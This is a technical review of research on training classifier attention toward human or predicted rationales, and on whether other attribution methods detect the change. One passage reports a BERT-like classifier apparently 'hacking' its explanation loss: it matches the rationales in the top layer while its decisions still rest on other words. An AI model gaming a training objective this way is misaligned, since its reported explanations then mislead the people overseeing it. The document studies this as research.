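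Mixing is also strong in BERT, but each position's vector keeps some information about its own word. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each vector. A word's contribution to its own vector falls with every layer, but it usually remains the largest single contributor, and most of the rest comes from nearby words. They could often recover the original word from its vector, though less reliably in later layers. A last-layer attention weight in BERT therefore reflects both the word at that position and its neighbours. For a rationale made of whole sentences, mixing between nearby words in the same sentence does little harm.

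### Keeping each vector close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder argue that a text classifier has no reason to preserve individual words, since its loss rewards only the right label. They tried two objectives that provide one. The first, tying, penalises the distance between the vector hₜ at each position and the embedding eₜ, the vector that represents the word before the encoder reads the text:

L_tying = (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

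T is the number of words and δ is the weight of the penalty. The second objective, masked language modelling, hides 15 per cent of the words at random and trains the model to predict them from the vectors at their positions, using the same encoder as the classifier. The total loss includes this prediction loss with weight η. Neither objective sets a target for the attention.

They tested a one-layer BiLSTM on two-class versions of five datasets: SST, AG News, 20 Newsgroups, IMDb and hospital notes on anemia. After training, they made the attention weights uniform or shuffled them. Each cell gives the original F1, followed by the drops in points under uniform and shuffled attention.

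| Dataset | Neither objective | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (2.8, 5.0) | 83.5 (7.0, 18.0) | 82.8 (5.9, 15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (2.3, 3.9) | 95.0 (3.3, 14.6) | 95.2 (1.5, 6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (9.8, 14.1) | 91.4 (39.7, 43.2) | 91.5 (76.3, 66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (10.0, 13.4) | 87.1 (56.2, 43.3) | 87.5 (22.8, 26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (21.6, 22.4) | 91.3 (31.4, 27.6) | 89.7 (35.0, 37.7) |

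Tying made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights and lowered F1 by about one point. Jain and Wallace had found attention easy to replace in this same experiment. The average probability from a single word also fell, from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST and from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News, so most words now had little effect on their own. The masked-word objective was less reliable. When the attention function was changed to the dot product, shuffling lowered the score on SST by 5.4 points with this objective and by 6.5 without it.

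F1 exaggerates some of the drops because it reaches zero when a model stops finding any positive cases, which can happen after a small shift in its probabilities. *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, a doctoral thesis (Tutek, 2022), adds the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, to catch changes that F1 misses or exaggerates. It also extends the experiment to three types of recurrent network with one to three layers. On average, regularisation lowered F1 under altered attention by 0.14 and raised the Brier score by 0.07. The masked-word objective was again the weaker one. In the two film-review datasets, tying also moved attention towards words in a sentiment lexicon. On SST, the share of attention on these words rose from 25 to 38 per cent, a gain in plausibility without any human rationales.

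Altering the weights shows that attention affects the output, but not that each weight applies to the word at its position. To test that, Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between words' embeddings and their vectors, which measures how much one reveals about the other. With tying, it rose from 2.32 to 4.87 on SST. Since tying minimises the distance between the embeddings and the vectors, the rise mainly confirms that the training worked. Tutek and Šnajder did not delete the attended words from the input, which is the test that makes the SaLoss results persuasive.

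### From recurrent networks to transformers

Deeper networks weaken the effect. With three LSTM layers instead of one, uniform attention lowered the tied IMDb model's score by 7.6 points instead of 56.2, and the ordinary model's by 1.2 instead of 10.0. Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary, and a few of the three-layer models did not follow the pattern. The results still give some reason for caution about BERT, which has 12 layers.

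Tutek separates two faults in recurrent networks that might carry over to transformers. In "lateral information leakage", information from other positions overwhelms a word's own information. In "vertical information blockage", the network's gates erase a word's information before it reaches the output. Transformers avoid blockage because their residual connections add each layer's input to its output, but these connections do not stop other words' information from accumulating.

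Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, applied tying and a conicity penalty to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They measured how well four attribution methods agreed with one another, using Pearson correlation averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Neither | Conicity penalty | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
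| TREC (question types) | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| IMDb | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement on every dataset while F1 stayed within 0.02 of the ordinary model's. The conicity penalty had no effect on two of them. This is a partial replication at best, because Jukić and colleagues did not test DistilBERT's attention weights. They acknowledge that agreement between methods is evidence of faithfulness only if most methods are already close to the truth, and that their findings may not extend to models with other kinds of pretraining.

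They found lower agreement on texts that the model learnt easily than on ambiguous ones, at 0.24 against 0.36 on SST without tying. They suggest that easy texts contain so much evidence for the label that small changes to the input barely affect the output, which makes importance hard to estimate. This is a problem for coupling losses if attention and predicted rationales behave similarly, because the loss would penalise disagreement most where several choices of evidence were equally good.

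### Changing the weights but not the vectors

The gradient of ARSJoint's coupling loss can reach the encoder, but the loss does not reward keeping sentences separate, and mixing them even makes it easier to satisfy. In the fully mixed review above, attention could move to any predicted rationale without changing the label, so the label loss would not penalise a wrong one. If the vectors stayed separate, moving attention away from "great" would worsen the prediction and increase the label loss. Agreement would then be harder to achieve but more informative.

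On long inputs, an attention head's weights can also change without changing its output. A head in BERT computes a weighted sum of vectors that span at most 64 dimensions. Brunner and colleagues prove that if a text has more than 65 tokens, infinitely many attention distributions generally give exactly the same output. Training could therefore remove part of a penalty on such a head by changing the attention weights in ways that don't affect the prediction. This concern applies to SaLoss on the trial abstracts, which average 363 words. It applies much less to ARSJoint's attention over the sentences of one abstract, because that attention has few weights and large vectors.

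The closest experiment on changing only the weights comes from Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can give words a weight of exactly zero, and measured how widely the influence on each vector was spread over the input words. On a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally), the score on IMDb went from 0.71 to 0.72 in a BiLSTM and from 0.76 to 0.72 in a transformer, so the vectors stayed almost as mixed as before. On IMDb, attention's correlation with the importance of the input words also fell as sparsity increased. Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity spreads importance over more words, but the negative correlations they report between sparsity and this spread seem to imply the opposite. The experiment also did not specify which words should receive attention, so it does not show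 the effect of training attention towards particular words with a loss.

Sparsity looks more promising in more recent work on language models, but for a different kind of explanation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces how a model completes a prompt asking for the opposite of "large". After the model was trained for sparse attention, five attention components carried 80 per cent of the measured influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", while the dense model needed a far more complicated circuit. This analysis follows information through the layers, so it does not assume that a position still represents its original word.

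Mohankumar and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence that changing the vectors can work where changing the attention weights may not. They added conicity, multiplied by a coefficient λ, to the training loss of an LSTM. They then trained a generator to find a predicted rationale, a short selection of words from which the classifier could still predict the label. No loss tied attention to these rationales, yet the share of attention on them rose on all eight classification datasets, from 0.35 to 0.62 on SST and from 0.47 to 0.76 on IMDb. On Amazon reviews, the share rose only from 0.35 to 0.40 while the rationales became about 50% longer, so attention was no better focused. But on six of the eight datasets, attention rose by more than rationale length did. Agreement with gradients also improved on 13 of the 14 datasets. Mixing apparently caused much of the disagreement that a coupling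 loss would penalise in these models.

The SaLoss results are evidence against treating mixing as a strict limit. SaLoss penalises only the weights, yet deleting the attended words changed the prediction sooner on four of five datasets. Perhaps the penalty indirectly reduced mixing, as Chrysostomou and Aletras expected, or perhaps the last layers of BERT preserve enough of each word for the weights to be useful. Measuring the vectors in their models would help to decide between these explanations.

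Separating the vectors has a drawback that barely shows on most of these datasets. An encoder has to combine information from both words to represent "not good" correctly, but tying penalises it for moving the vector for "good" away from the word's usual meaning. This hardly matters on IMDb, where a network that processes each word in isolation reached 88.3 per cent accuracy in Mohankumar and colleagues' experiments, against 89.5 for an ordinary LSTM. On questions about CNN articles, the same kind of network reached only 37.4 per cent against the LSTM's 63.1, and the conicity penalty lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 58.2. Scientific claim checking probably resembles the CNN task more than IMDb. For example, a sentence that reports fewer infections among people who took "it" can support a claim about vitamin D only if its vector contains information from the sentence that names the vitamin.

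## Ferreira, Titov and Aziz: do other attribution methods register the change?

If training attention on human rationales makes a classifier rely more on the marked words, other measures of word importance should change too. Mathew and colleagues' HateXplain results had already given some reason to doubt this, because their recurrent model's attention moved much closer to the human rationales while its LIME scores barely did. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025) tested this systematically in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained one explanation of a sentiment classifier to match human rationales, then scored the same words with attribution methods not used in training. Because the rationales came from humans, the results are only indirect evidence about predicted rationales.

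### One local method and five global ones

The classifier was BigBird-RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder similar to BERT that can read longer texts. It predicts whether a text is positive or negative from the classification token's final vector. Ferreira and colleagues trained it on 6,920 film-review sentences from SST-2, with a rationale for each sentence that they obtained with an existing heuristic. The loss was

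L = L_label + λ L_expl

where L_expl is the mean absolute difference between the explanation's scores and the rationale. When the explanation is attention, each of the k marked tokens has a target of 1/k. Their main results are averages over 15 random seeds, which makes them more reliable than most of the single-run results for coupling losses.

They scored the tokens in six ways:

| Method | What a token's score measures |
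|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | The classification token's attention to that position in the last layer, averaged over heads |
| Attention rollout | The token's share after multiplying the attention matrices of all layers |
| Input × gradient | The token's embedding multiplied by the gradient of the label's score |
| ALTI | How much the token contributes to each attention block's output, combined across layers |
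| DecompX | The part of the final vector that comes from the token |
| DecompX with classifier | The part of the label's score that comes from the token |

Top-layer attention is a local method because it describes a single layer, whose input vectors already mix information from many words. The other five are global methods, which trace the output back through the network to the original tokens.

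Abnar and Zuidema introduced rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout represents each layer's residual connection by averaging the attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, then multiplies the results from the first layer to the last:

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁, where Â = ½A + ½I

The fixed half-and-half split is a simplification, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's vectors change.

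Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, designed ALTI to measure each layer more realistically. Write yᵢ for an attention block's output at position i and Tᵢ(xⱼ) for the vector that position j adds to it. Tᵢ(xⱼ) includes the attention weight, and also the residual connection when i = j. ALTI scores the contribution as

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁)

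and rescales the scores to sum to 1. A vector close to the output therefore counts for a lot. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of scores across layers, as rollout does.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object in *DecompX* that reducing each contribution to one number discards information about its direction. DecompX instead keeps a separate vector for every input token and carries it through all the layers. Activation functions make this difficult because they are not linear. If a unit receives 2 from one word and 1 from another, and the activation function turns the total of 3 into 2.4, DecompX multiplies both contributions by 0.8 to give 1.6 and 0.8. The parts always add up to the model's real output, but this way of dividing it is a convention.

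### What changed when attention matched the rationales

Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement with the rationales by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. They multiply it by 100, so 50 is chance. These are the averages on the SST-2 development set:

| Method | No guidance | Attention trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 |
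| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| DecompX with classifier | 58.5 | 58.4 |

Attention went from favouring unmarked tokens to favouring marked ones, while four of the five global methods stayed within 0.3 points of their original scores. The fifth, ALTI, rose by 5.5 points, much more than chance variation between seeds would explain. But ALTI uses the top-layer attention weights, so it could rise even if nothing else in the model had changed. Stronger training gave results that support this reading. When Ferreira and colleagues trained the model on the attention loss alone, without labels, ALTI reached 78.2 while DecompX fell to 53.0.

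A method could reorder the tokens without favouring the marked ones and so without changing its AUC. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compared the token rankings of guided and unguided models. For every method except attention, the rankings from guided and unguided models agreed about as well as those from two unguided models with different seeds. The pattern was similar on 50 Yelp reviews, where attention rose from 51.9 to 69.7 and DecompX with the classifier went from 59.5 to 59.1. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that SHAP explanations did not follow changes in attention.

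Researchers have often credited attention training with making classifiers more robust to new kinds of text, assuming that the classifiers learn to rely on better evidence. Here the average F1 rose on all four of the other review datasets, including from 91.01 to 93.10 on one set of film reviews and from 94.41 to 95.09 on Yelp. Much of the improvement came from having fewer runs that failed badly, and only the Yelp difference is more than twice its standard error. Greater reliance on the marked words is unlikely to explain the gains, since the global methods detected almost no increase in it. Among models trained with different seeds, those whose attributions agreed better with the rationales were no better at classifying new kinds of text.

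### Satisfying the loss without changing the decision

The residual connection offers one explanation. Suppose annotators mark "great" in a review, but the classifier relies on "sequel". In the lower layers, the classification token can gather information about "sequel" in its vector. Training can direct the token's top-layer attention to "great" while the residual connection still carries the information about "sequel" to the output. The predicted label can stay the same if the vector added by top-layer attention has little effect on it.

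Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues give some support for this in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). In the models they tested, considerably less than half of a position's new vector came from other positions, and the rest came from its own old vector. They did not test this classifier, whose classification token might behave differently, but the attention in one layer often has less influence than its weights suggest.

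A second explanation is that information mixes between words, so the vector for "great" may already contain information about "sequel". Under either explanation, the attention changes but the classifier still relies on the same word.

The loss is even easier to satisfy because Ferreira and colleagues, following earlier work, multiply the attention weights by 100 and apply another softmax before comparing them with the target. A modest change in the weights is therefore enough. In a 25-token sentence with five marked tokens, for example, each marked token might have an attention weight of 0.08 and each unmarked one 0.03. The unmarked tokens then receive 60 per cent of the attention, but after rescaling the marked tokens have 97 per cent. L_expl falls to 0.002, compared with 0.064 for uniform attention, and the AUC is a perfect 100.

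Ferreira and colleagues also measured agreement with the rationales in each layer and found that attention training improved it only in the top layer. They conclude that the model was "hacking" the loss while still relying on unmarked words in its lower layers. Their measurements fit this account, but they did not trace an individual prediction through the network to confirm it.

A loss on rollout makes this harder because it rewards appropriate attention in every layer. Rollout at layer l depends on rollout at layer l − 1, so the gradient includes a term for the attention in each layer below. A loss on top-layer attention can also change the lower layers, since they produce the vectors used to compute the top-layer weights, but it doesn't reward the lower layers for attending to marked words.

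### Forcing agreement through the whole network

Training on the global methods at first had almost no effect. A loss on rollout raised its AUC only from 27.9 to 28.7, and a loss on input × gradient raised that method's AUC from 50.7 to 53.8. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen λ for classification performance from values no higher than 1.4. The rollout loss ended at 0.064, twice the 0.032 it reached when they trained on it alone. That difference of 0.032 is small compared with the label loss of 0.69 for guessing between two classes, so removing it would have lowered the total loss very little. When they raised λ to as much as 100, the explanation loss fell, but the label loss rose, by more with rollout than with attention.

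They therefore turned the explanation loss into a constraint:

minimise L_label subject to L_expl ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest value that L_expl reached without the label loss. During training, the weight on L_expl adjusts to keep L_expl near b. The table gives the AUC on the development set for each constrained method, followed by classification F1.

| Measure | No guidance | Attention constrained | Rollout constrained | Input × gradient constrained |
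|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 | 42.9 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 81.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 56.8 | 81.3 | 64.8 |
| DecompX with classifier | 58.5 | 57.6 | 76.9 | 61.3 |
| F1, SST-2 test set | 94.36 | 94.45 | 91.11 | 91.59 |
| F1, other film reviews | 91.01 | 90.59 | 89.56 | 75.80 |

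Constraining attention brought it even closer to the rationales without lowering F1 on the SST-2 test set, but DecompX's score still did not improve. Constraining rollout raised every method's score, including that of input × gradient, which does not use the attention weights directly. On the Yelp reviews, the score for DecompX with the classifier also rose, from 59.5 to 65.5. These increases are much better evidence that the network had come to use the marked words more.

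The constraint lowered F1 on all five datasets. On the SST-2 test set, F1 fell from 94.36 to 91.11, or from roughly six errors per hundred sentences to nine, and on the other four it fell by between 1.5 and 2.5 points. Constraining input × gradient was less stable, and only about one training run in three reached low values for both losses. Even among the 15 models they kept, F1 on the other film reviews had a standard deviation of 15 points.

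Ferreira and colleagues conclude that relying more on the marked words made the classifier less robust. The experiment does not quite isolate that cause, because the rollout constraint also restricts how every layer can combine words. A classifier may need to attend to an unmarked word to interpret a marked one, for example to work out what "it" refers to. Training a separate classifier on only the marked words, without constraining its attention, would help show whether robustness fell because those words were poor evidence or because the constraint limited how the model could process them.

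High agreement across all the methods is also weak evidence that a model has learnt its task. When Ferreira and colleagues trained on the rollout loss alone, DecompX with the classifier reached 77.1, slightly above the 76.9 in the table, although that model had never learnt to predict the labels. Attribution methods estimate which words influence the output, and a model can be influenced by the right words and still predict the wrong label.

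### Could the attribution methods have missed a change?

One possible reply is that attribution methods are themselves unreliable, so their failure to detect a change proves little. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, give good evidence for this concern. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels, so that no token or position carried any information about the label. The explanations should therefore have favoured no token or position, but all six methods tested showed systematic preferences. On sequences of full stops and commas, for example, plain gradients for ModernBERT strongly favoured the start of the text, while integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. The six methods included input × gradient but not ALTI or DecompX.

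Attribution methods may also disagree for legitimate reasons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when two methods measure the same quantity in the same way, and that common pairs of methods do not. By this standard, the gap between the AUC of 78.6 for attention and 58.4 for DecompX with the classifier would not by itself prove that the attention was misleading.

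However, this study mainly compares two models scored with the same method. If DecompX always favours certain words, it should do so in both the guided and the unguided model, and most of the bias should cancel out. The more serious worry is that a method might be too insensitive to detect a real change. The constrained rollout models help to rule this out, since all the methods that had failed to respond to attention training responded strongly to them. Those models had changed in every layer, though, so the methods might still miss a smaller change.

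Rollout is a weak test of whether the classifier changed. By the last layer, it has averaged attention over all the layers below, which tends to make the mixture of words similar across positions. Moving the top-layer attention from one position to another then barely affects the result. Rollout's AUC would probably have stayed near 27.9 whether or not the classifier had changed, so the DecompX and input × gradient results are more informative.

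Ferreira and colleagues also checked the attribution methods with sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, in which ALTI and the two versions of DecompX did best, but they ran these tests only on the unguided classifier. They could also have deleted the marked words from the input of both guided and unguided models and compared how far the predictions fell. This would have tested reliance on those words without any attribution method. Deleting words can make the text unnatural, which is a problem for such tests, but agreement between the deletion and attribution results would have made the conclusion much stronger.

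Experiments on images show that training a model's explanations can sometimes change what the model uses. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes digit classifiers trained on pictures with small squares added as a misleading clue. Penalising the squares' gradient-based importance lowered their importance under integrated gradients from 23.1 to 0.0 per cent. Two methods not used in this training also gave lower values, falling from 38.7 to 13.3 per cent for Grad-CAM and from 59.8 to 32.1 per cent for LIME. Accuracy on test images, where relying on the squares misled the unguided model, rose from 78.9 to 98.8 per cent. This matches the accuracy of a classifier trained without the squares and is evidence, independent of any attribution method, that the model's decisions changed.

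*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ties the training explanation even more closely to the model's behaviour. The method searches for the image regions that best preserve the prediction when kept and most reduce it when removed, then penalises influential regions outside the object. Other attribution methods also pointed to the object more often in five of six comparisons, and for one network the rate rose from 37.9 to 48.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues caution that such agreement doesn't prove that the model relies on the object. Both image experiments penalised the input's effect on the output. Such a penalty is harder to satisfy superficially than one on a single layer's attention.

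### From human rationales to predicted ones

The experiment used one pretrained model and one task, sentiment analysis. It still gives reason to doubt that ARSJoint's coupling loss changes what its decisions are based on, because that loss also applies to one layer of attention above a deep encoder.

The two architectures differ in ways that affect this inference. ARSJoint computes its document vector as a weighted average of sentence vectors, with no residual connection around it, so the first route in the "sequel" example does not exist in the same form. But the encoder can still mix information between sentences. Because it reads the claim and the abstract together, the claim vector may also contain information from the abstract, and the retrieval module multiplies the document vector by this claim vector. Either mechanism could let retrieval depend on a sentence that receives little attention.

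Ferreira and colleagues used fixed targets, so the model could lower the explanation loss only by changing the explanation. A predicted rationale is trainable, so the model can also lower the loss by moving the rationale towards the attention, which this study did not test. Suppose that retrieval relies on the background sentence in the vitamin D abstract, while the rationale module correctly selects the sentence that reports fewer infections. If coupling shifts the rationale to the background sentence, the attention and the rationale will agree without any change in how retrieval works. Training the rationale module on human labels counteracts this shift, but how strongly depends on the loss weights.

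Attribution methods not used in training would then also agree better with the predicted rationale, because the rationale had moved towards the sentence that retrieval already used. The rationale would describe retrieval more faithfully but would be worse evidence for the claim. A test of ARSJoint would therefore need to compare the attribution scores of coupled and uncoupled models directly, and also measure how well each model's scores agree with a fixed set of human rationales. A global constraint like the one on rollout would not remove this ambiguity unless training also held the predicted rationale constant.

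## Herrewijnen and colleagues: do random tokens work as well as human rationales?

Researchers who train attention on human rationales usually compare the result with a model that has no attention loss. If the model with the loss does better, it may have learned from the rationales which words matter, or the loss may have helped for another reason, such as slowing overfitting. Training attention towards random words can separate these explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues ran this control on text classifiers in 2026. They used human rationales, so their results are only indirect evidence about predicted ones.

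### How the control works

For each training text with r marked tokens, Herrewijnen and colleagues picked r tokens at random, using only unmarked ones where possible, and trained attention towards those instead. In some short texts most tokens are marked, so the target is all the unmarked ones. The control therefore directs attention to words that annotators did not mark, which makes it harsher than a truly random choice.

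They applied the loss to the classification token's last-layer attention, averaged over heads, and tried five versions:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | Difference between the attention and target distributions |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the gap at each token |
| Mean squared error | Average squared gap at each token |
| Attention mass | Total attention on tokens outside the target |
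| Order loss | Target tokens that receive less attention than other tokens |

Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later encoder of the same kind, to classify sentiment in long film reviews (IMDb) and short snippets (SST), detect hate speech (HateXplain), and identify whether a comment is for or against a topic (VAST). They trained each model on 100, 200 or 500 texts or on the full set, with three random seeds. They first scaled the attention loss to match the label loss at the start of training, then searched for a weight between 0.1 and 100. The attention term therefore had far more influence than the tiny one in SaLoss.

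But on long texts the two targets are quite similar. Both come from a softmax over zeros and ones, which gives a chosen token only e (about 2.7) times the weight of an unchosen one. The average IMDb review has 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. The human target gives those 33 tokens 16 per cent of the attention, and the random target gives them 6 per cent. Similar results on IMDb would therefore be weak evidence that the content of the rationales doesn't matter.

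### Similar gains in F1

The table shows F1 scores for BERT trained on IMDb reviews with the KL loss. The Yelp reviews test how well the model handles a different kind of text.

| Training reviews | Test reviews | No attention loss | Human target | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | IMDb | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 500 | Yelp | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1,472 | IMDb | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 1,472 | Yelp | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

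With 500 reviews, human and random targets both help a great deal and by about the same amount, but neither makes much difference with the full set. Averaged over the five losses, F1 on IMDb with 500 reviews is 0.89 for human targets and 0.87 for random ones, a difference of about three of the 189 test reviews. On the full SST set, however, human targets scored one or two points higher than random ones with four losses and the same with the fifth.

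The comparison between human and random targets is cleaner than the comparison with no attention loss, because Herrewijnen and colleagues searched for a new learning rate for each loss but apparently used the same one for both targets. With 20 trials per search, some of the chosen rates were poor. For KL on 200 SST snippets, the search chose a rate of 0.00000001, at which a model hardly learns. F1 was 0.46 with the human target and 0.47 with the random one, while the other four losses scored between 0.84 and 0.89. The model without an attention loss scored 0.37 on the same snippets. Some of the apparent benefit of attention training on small datasets may therefore be due to luck in the search. The published BERT scores for HateXplain can't be used to check this, because they are a copy of those for SST.

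A third kind of training, meant to spread attention evenly, did about as well as training without an attention loss. But the printed formula is the entropy of the attention, and minimising entropy concentrates attention, so this training may not have tested even attention.

Training attention to match human rationales did not make the SHAP explanations match them better. On the full SST set, the KL loss with human rationales raised the attention's AUC from 0.49 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, while the AUC of the SHAP scores fell from 0.64 to 0.61. On IMDb, both attention and SHAP agreed better with the rationales as the number of training reviews grew, but this also happened without an attention loss.

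### Noise against overfitting

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the attention loss acts mainly as noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could lower its training loss only by memorising. Without an attention loss, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The models with an attention loss did not overfit, and their loss curves looked much the same for human and random targets.

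The experiment is good evidence that the attention loss slows memorisation whatever its target. "Noise" may not be the right word, because the human rationales are not random and the random tokens seem to stay the same throughout training. Any second objective that competes for the same parameters might slow memorisation, and so might a lower learning rate.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) had found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, they studied two methods that train a model to be more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. They used a benchmark in which the common answers differ between training and test questions, so a model that has memorised common answers does badly. One of the methods raised test accuracy from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent with the human importance scores, to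 48.0 per cent with those scores inverted, and to 48.1 per cent with random scores. Accuracy on the training questions fell by 10 to 13 points in all these versions. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the image regions and trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1 per cent of the examples, and test accuracy reached 48.9 per cent.

The effect also appears, in part, in language models that write explanations. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate how natural a conversation sounds, with or without an explanation after the rating. Averaged over seven test sets, the mean squared error was 0.0179 with ratings alone and 0.0124 with real explanations. Replacing each explanation with random words taken from all the explanations gave an error of 0.0154, nearly half of the improvement. Random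 dictionary words gave only about a fifth of the improvement. The content of the explanations therefore mattered, but it accounted for only part of the gain, which a comparison with ratings alone would not have shown.

These results fit the finding of Ferreira and colleagues that relying more on marked words does not seem to explain better performance on new kinds of text.

### A planted cue

The targets differed most when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 IMDb reviews and planted a cue in 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them. They replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark in positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark in negative reviews. They tested the models on three versions of the test reviews: with the same cue, with no cue ("clean"), and with the cue reversed, so that positive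 reviews had question marks.

When 75 per cent of the training reviews contained the cue, BERT scored an F1 of 1.00 on reviews with the same cue, whatever the loss. On clean reviews, it scored 0.55 with no attention loss, 0.82 with KL to human rationales and 0.62 with KL to random tokens. The table gives the clean scores for every loss and the reversed scores from the mildest version of the experiment.

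| Loss | Clean, 75% planted: human | Clean, 75% planted: random | Reversed, 25% planted: human | Reversed, 25% planted: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mean squared error | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Attention mass | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Order loss | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| No attention loss | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

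The two KL models used the same loss and number of target tokens, and differed only in which tokens attention should favour. Any benefit from noise alone should have been the same for both. Favouring the cue can't explain the random target's worse result either, because Herrewijnen and colleagues never chose exclamation or question marks as random tokens. The gap of 0.20 therefore suggests that the choice of words mattered. Human targets were also clearly better with absolute and squared error and slightly better with attention mass, but no better with order loss.

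A likely reason is that the human rationales marked the words that express sentiment in every review. The labels alone gave BERT little training signal for learning which words those were, because punctuation was enough to predict the label in 375 of the 500 reviews.

This success did not extend to the reversed reviews. With the cue in 75 per cent of the training reviews, BERT's F1 on reversed reviews was 0.00 whether it was trained with no attention loss, KL to human rationales or KL to random tokens. That score means BERT got practically every review wrong, so it still followed the punctuation cue whenever it was present. Human rationales had taught it to use a review's wording when there was no cue, but not to ignore the cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe the overall result as lower sensitivity to spurious correlations, which overstates the result for BERT at the 75 per cent level.

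The milder versions of the experiment support Herrewijnen and colleagues' description better. With the cue in 25 per cent of the reviews, training attention towards human rationales with a squared-error loss raised BERT's reversed score from 0.07 to 0.27, compared with 0.09 for random tokens. With the cue in half of the reviews, they also varied the weight of the attention loss, and larger weights improved the reversed scores when the targets were human rationales.

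DeBERTa relied less on the cue even without an attention loss. At 75 per cent, its F1 on clean reviews was 0.88 without one. On reversed reviews, it scored 0.05 with no attention loss, 0.20 with absolute error to random tokens and 0.37 with absolute error to human rationales. The difference between random tokens and human rationales could easily be chance, because the score for human rationales has a reported standard deviation of 0.24 over three seeds. With KL, both targets gave a score of 0.06 on reversed reviews.

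Mistakes in the published tables make it hard to judge how reliable the gaps are. The standard deviations for clean reviews are identical to those for reviews with the cue in every row, so they are probably copies, and the variation between runs on clean reviews is unknown. DeBERTa's squared-error scores are also the same for both targets throughout. BERT's consistent results across several losses are better evidence than any single gap.

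The experiment also raises a doubt about SHAP. Training attention with a KL loss to human rationales raised BERT's clean F1 by 0.27, yet the AUC of the SHAP scores was 0.54 with and without that loss. Either SHAP did not detect a change in how BERT classifies reviews, or Herrewijnen and colleagues computed it on reviews with the cue, where both models would rely on the punctuation. They do not specify which reviews they used. Unchanged SHAP scores are therefore only modest evidence that attention training did not change how a model makes decisions.

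### Training that fails with random targets

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, found a case in which random targets removed the benefit completely. They trained a model that answers questions about images with four objectives at once: to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, to be uncertain when given only unmarked regions, to give unmarked regions little importance, and to match its gradient-based importance scores to the human marks. On computer-generated scenes with a changed mix of answers, accuracy rose from 36.8 to 43.8 per cent, but with random marks it fell to 33.3 per cent. On photographs, it rose from 31.8 to 34.9 per cent with human marks and fell to 29.9 per cent with random ones.

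Much of this training targets how the model behaves when regions are missing, so the model cannot satisfy it by changing its attention alone. Ying and colleagues also tried supervising attention weights in early experiments, but dropped this because it did not seem to work. Training a model to answer from random regions teaches it to guess when the evidence is missing, so it is unsurprising that accuracy fell below the original.

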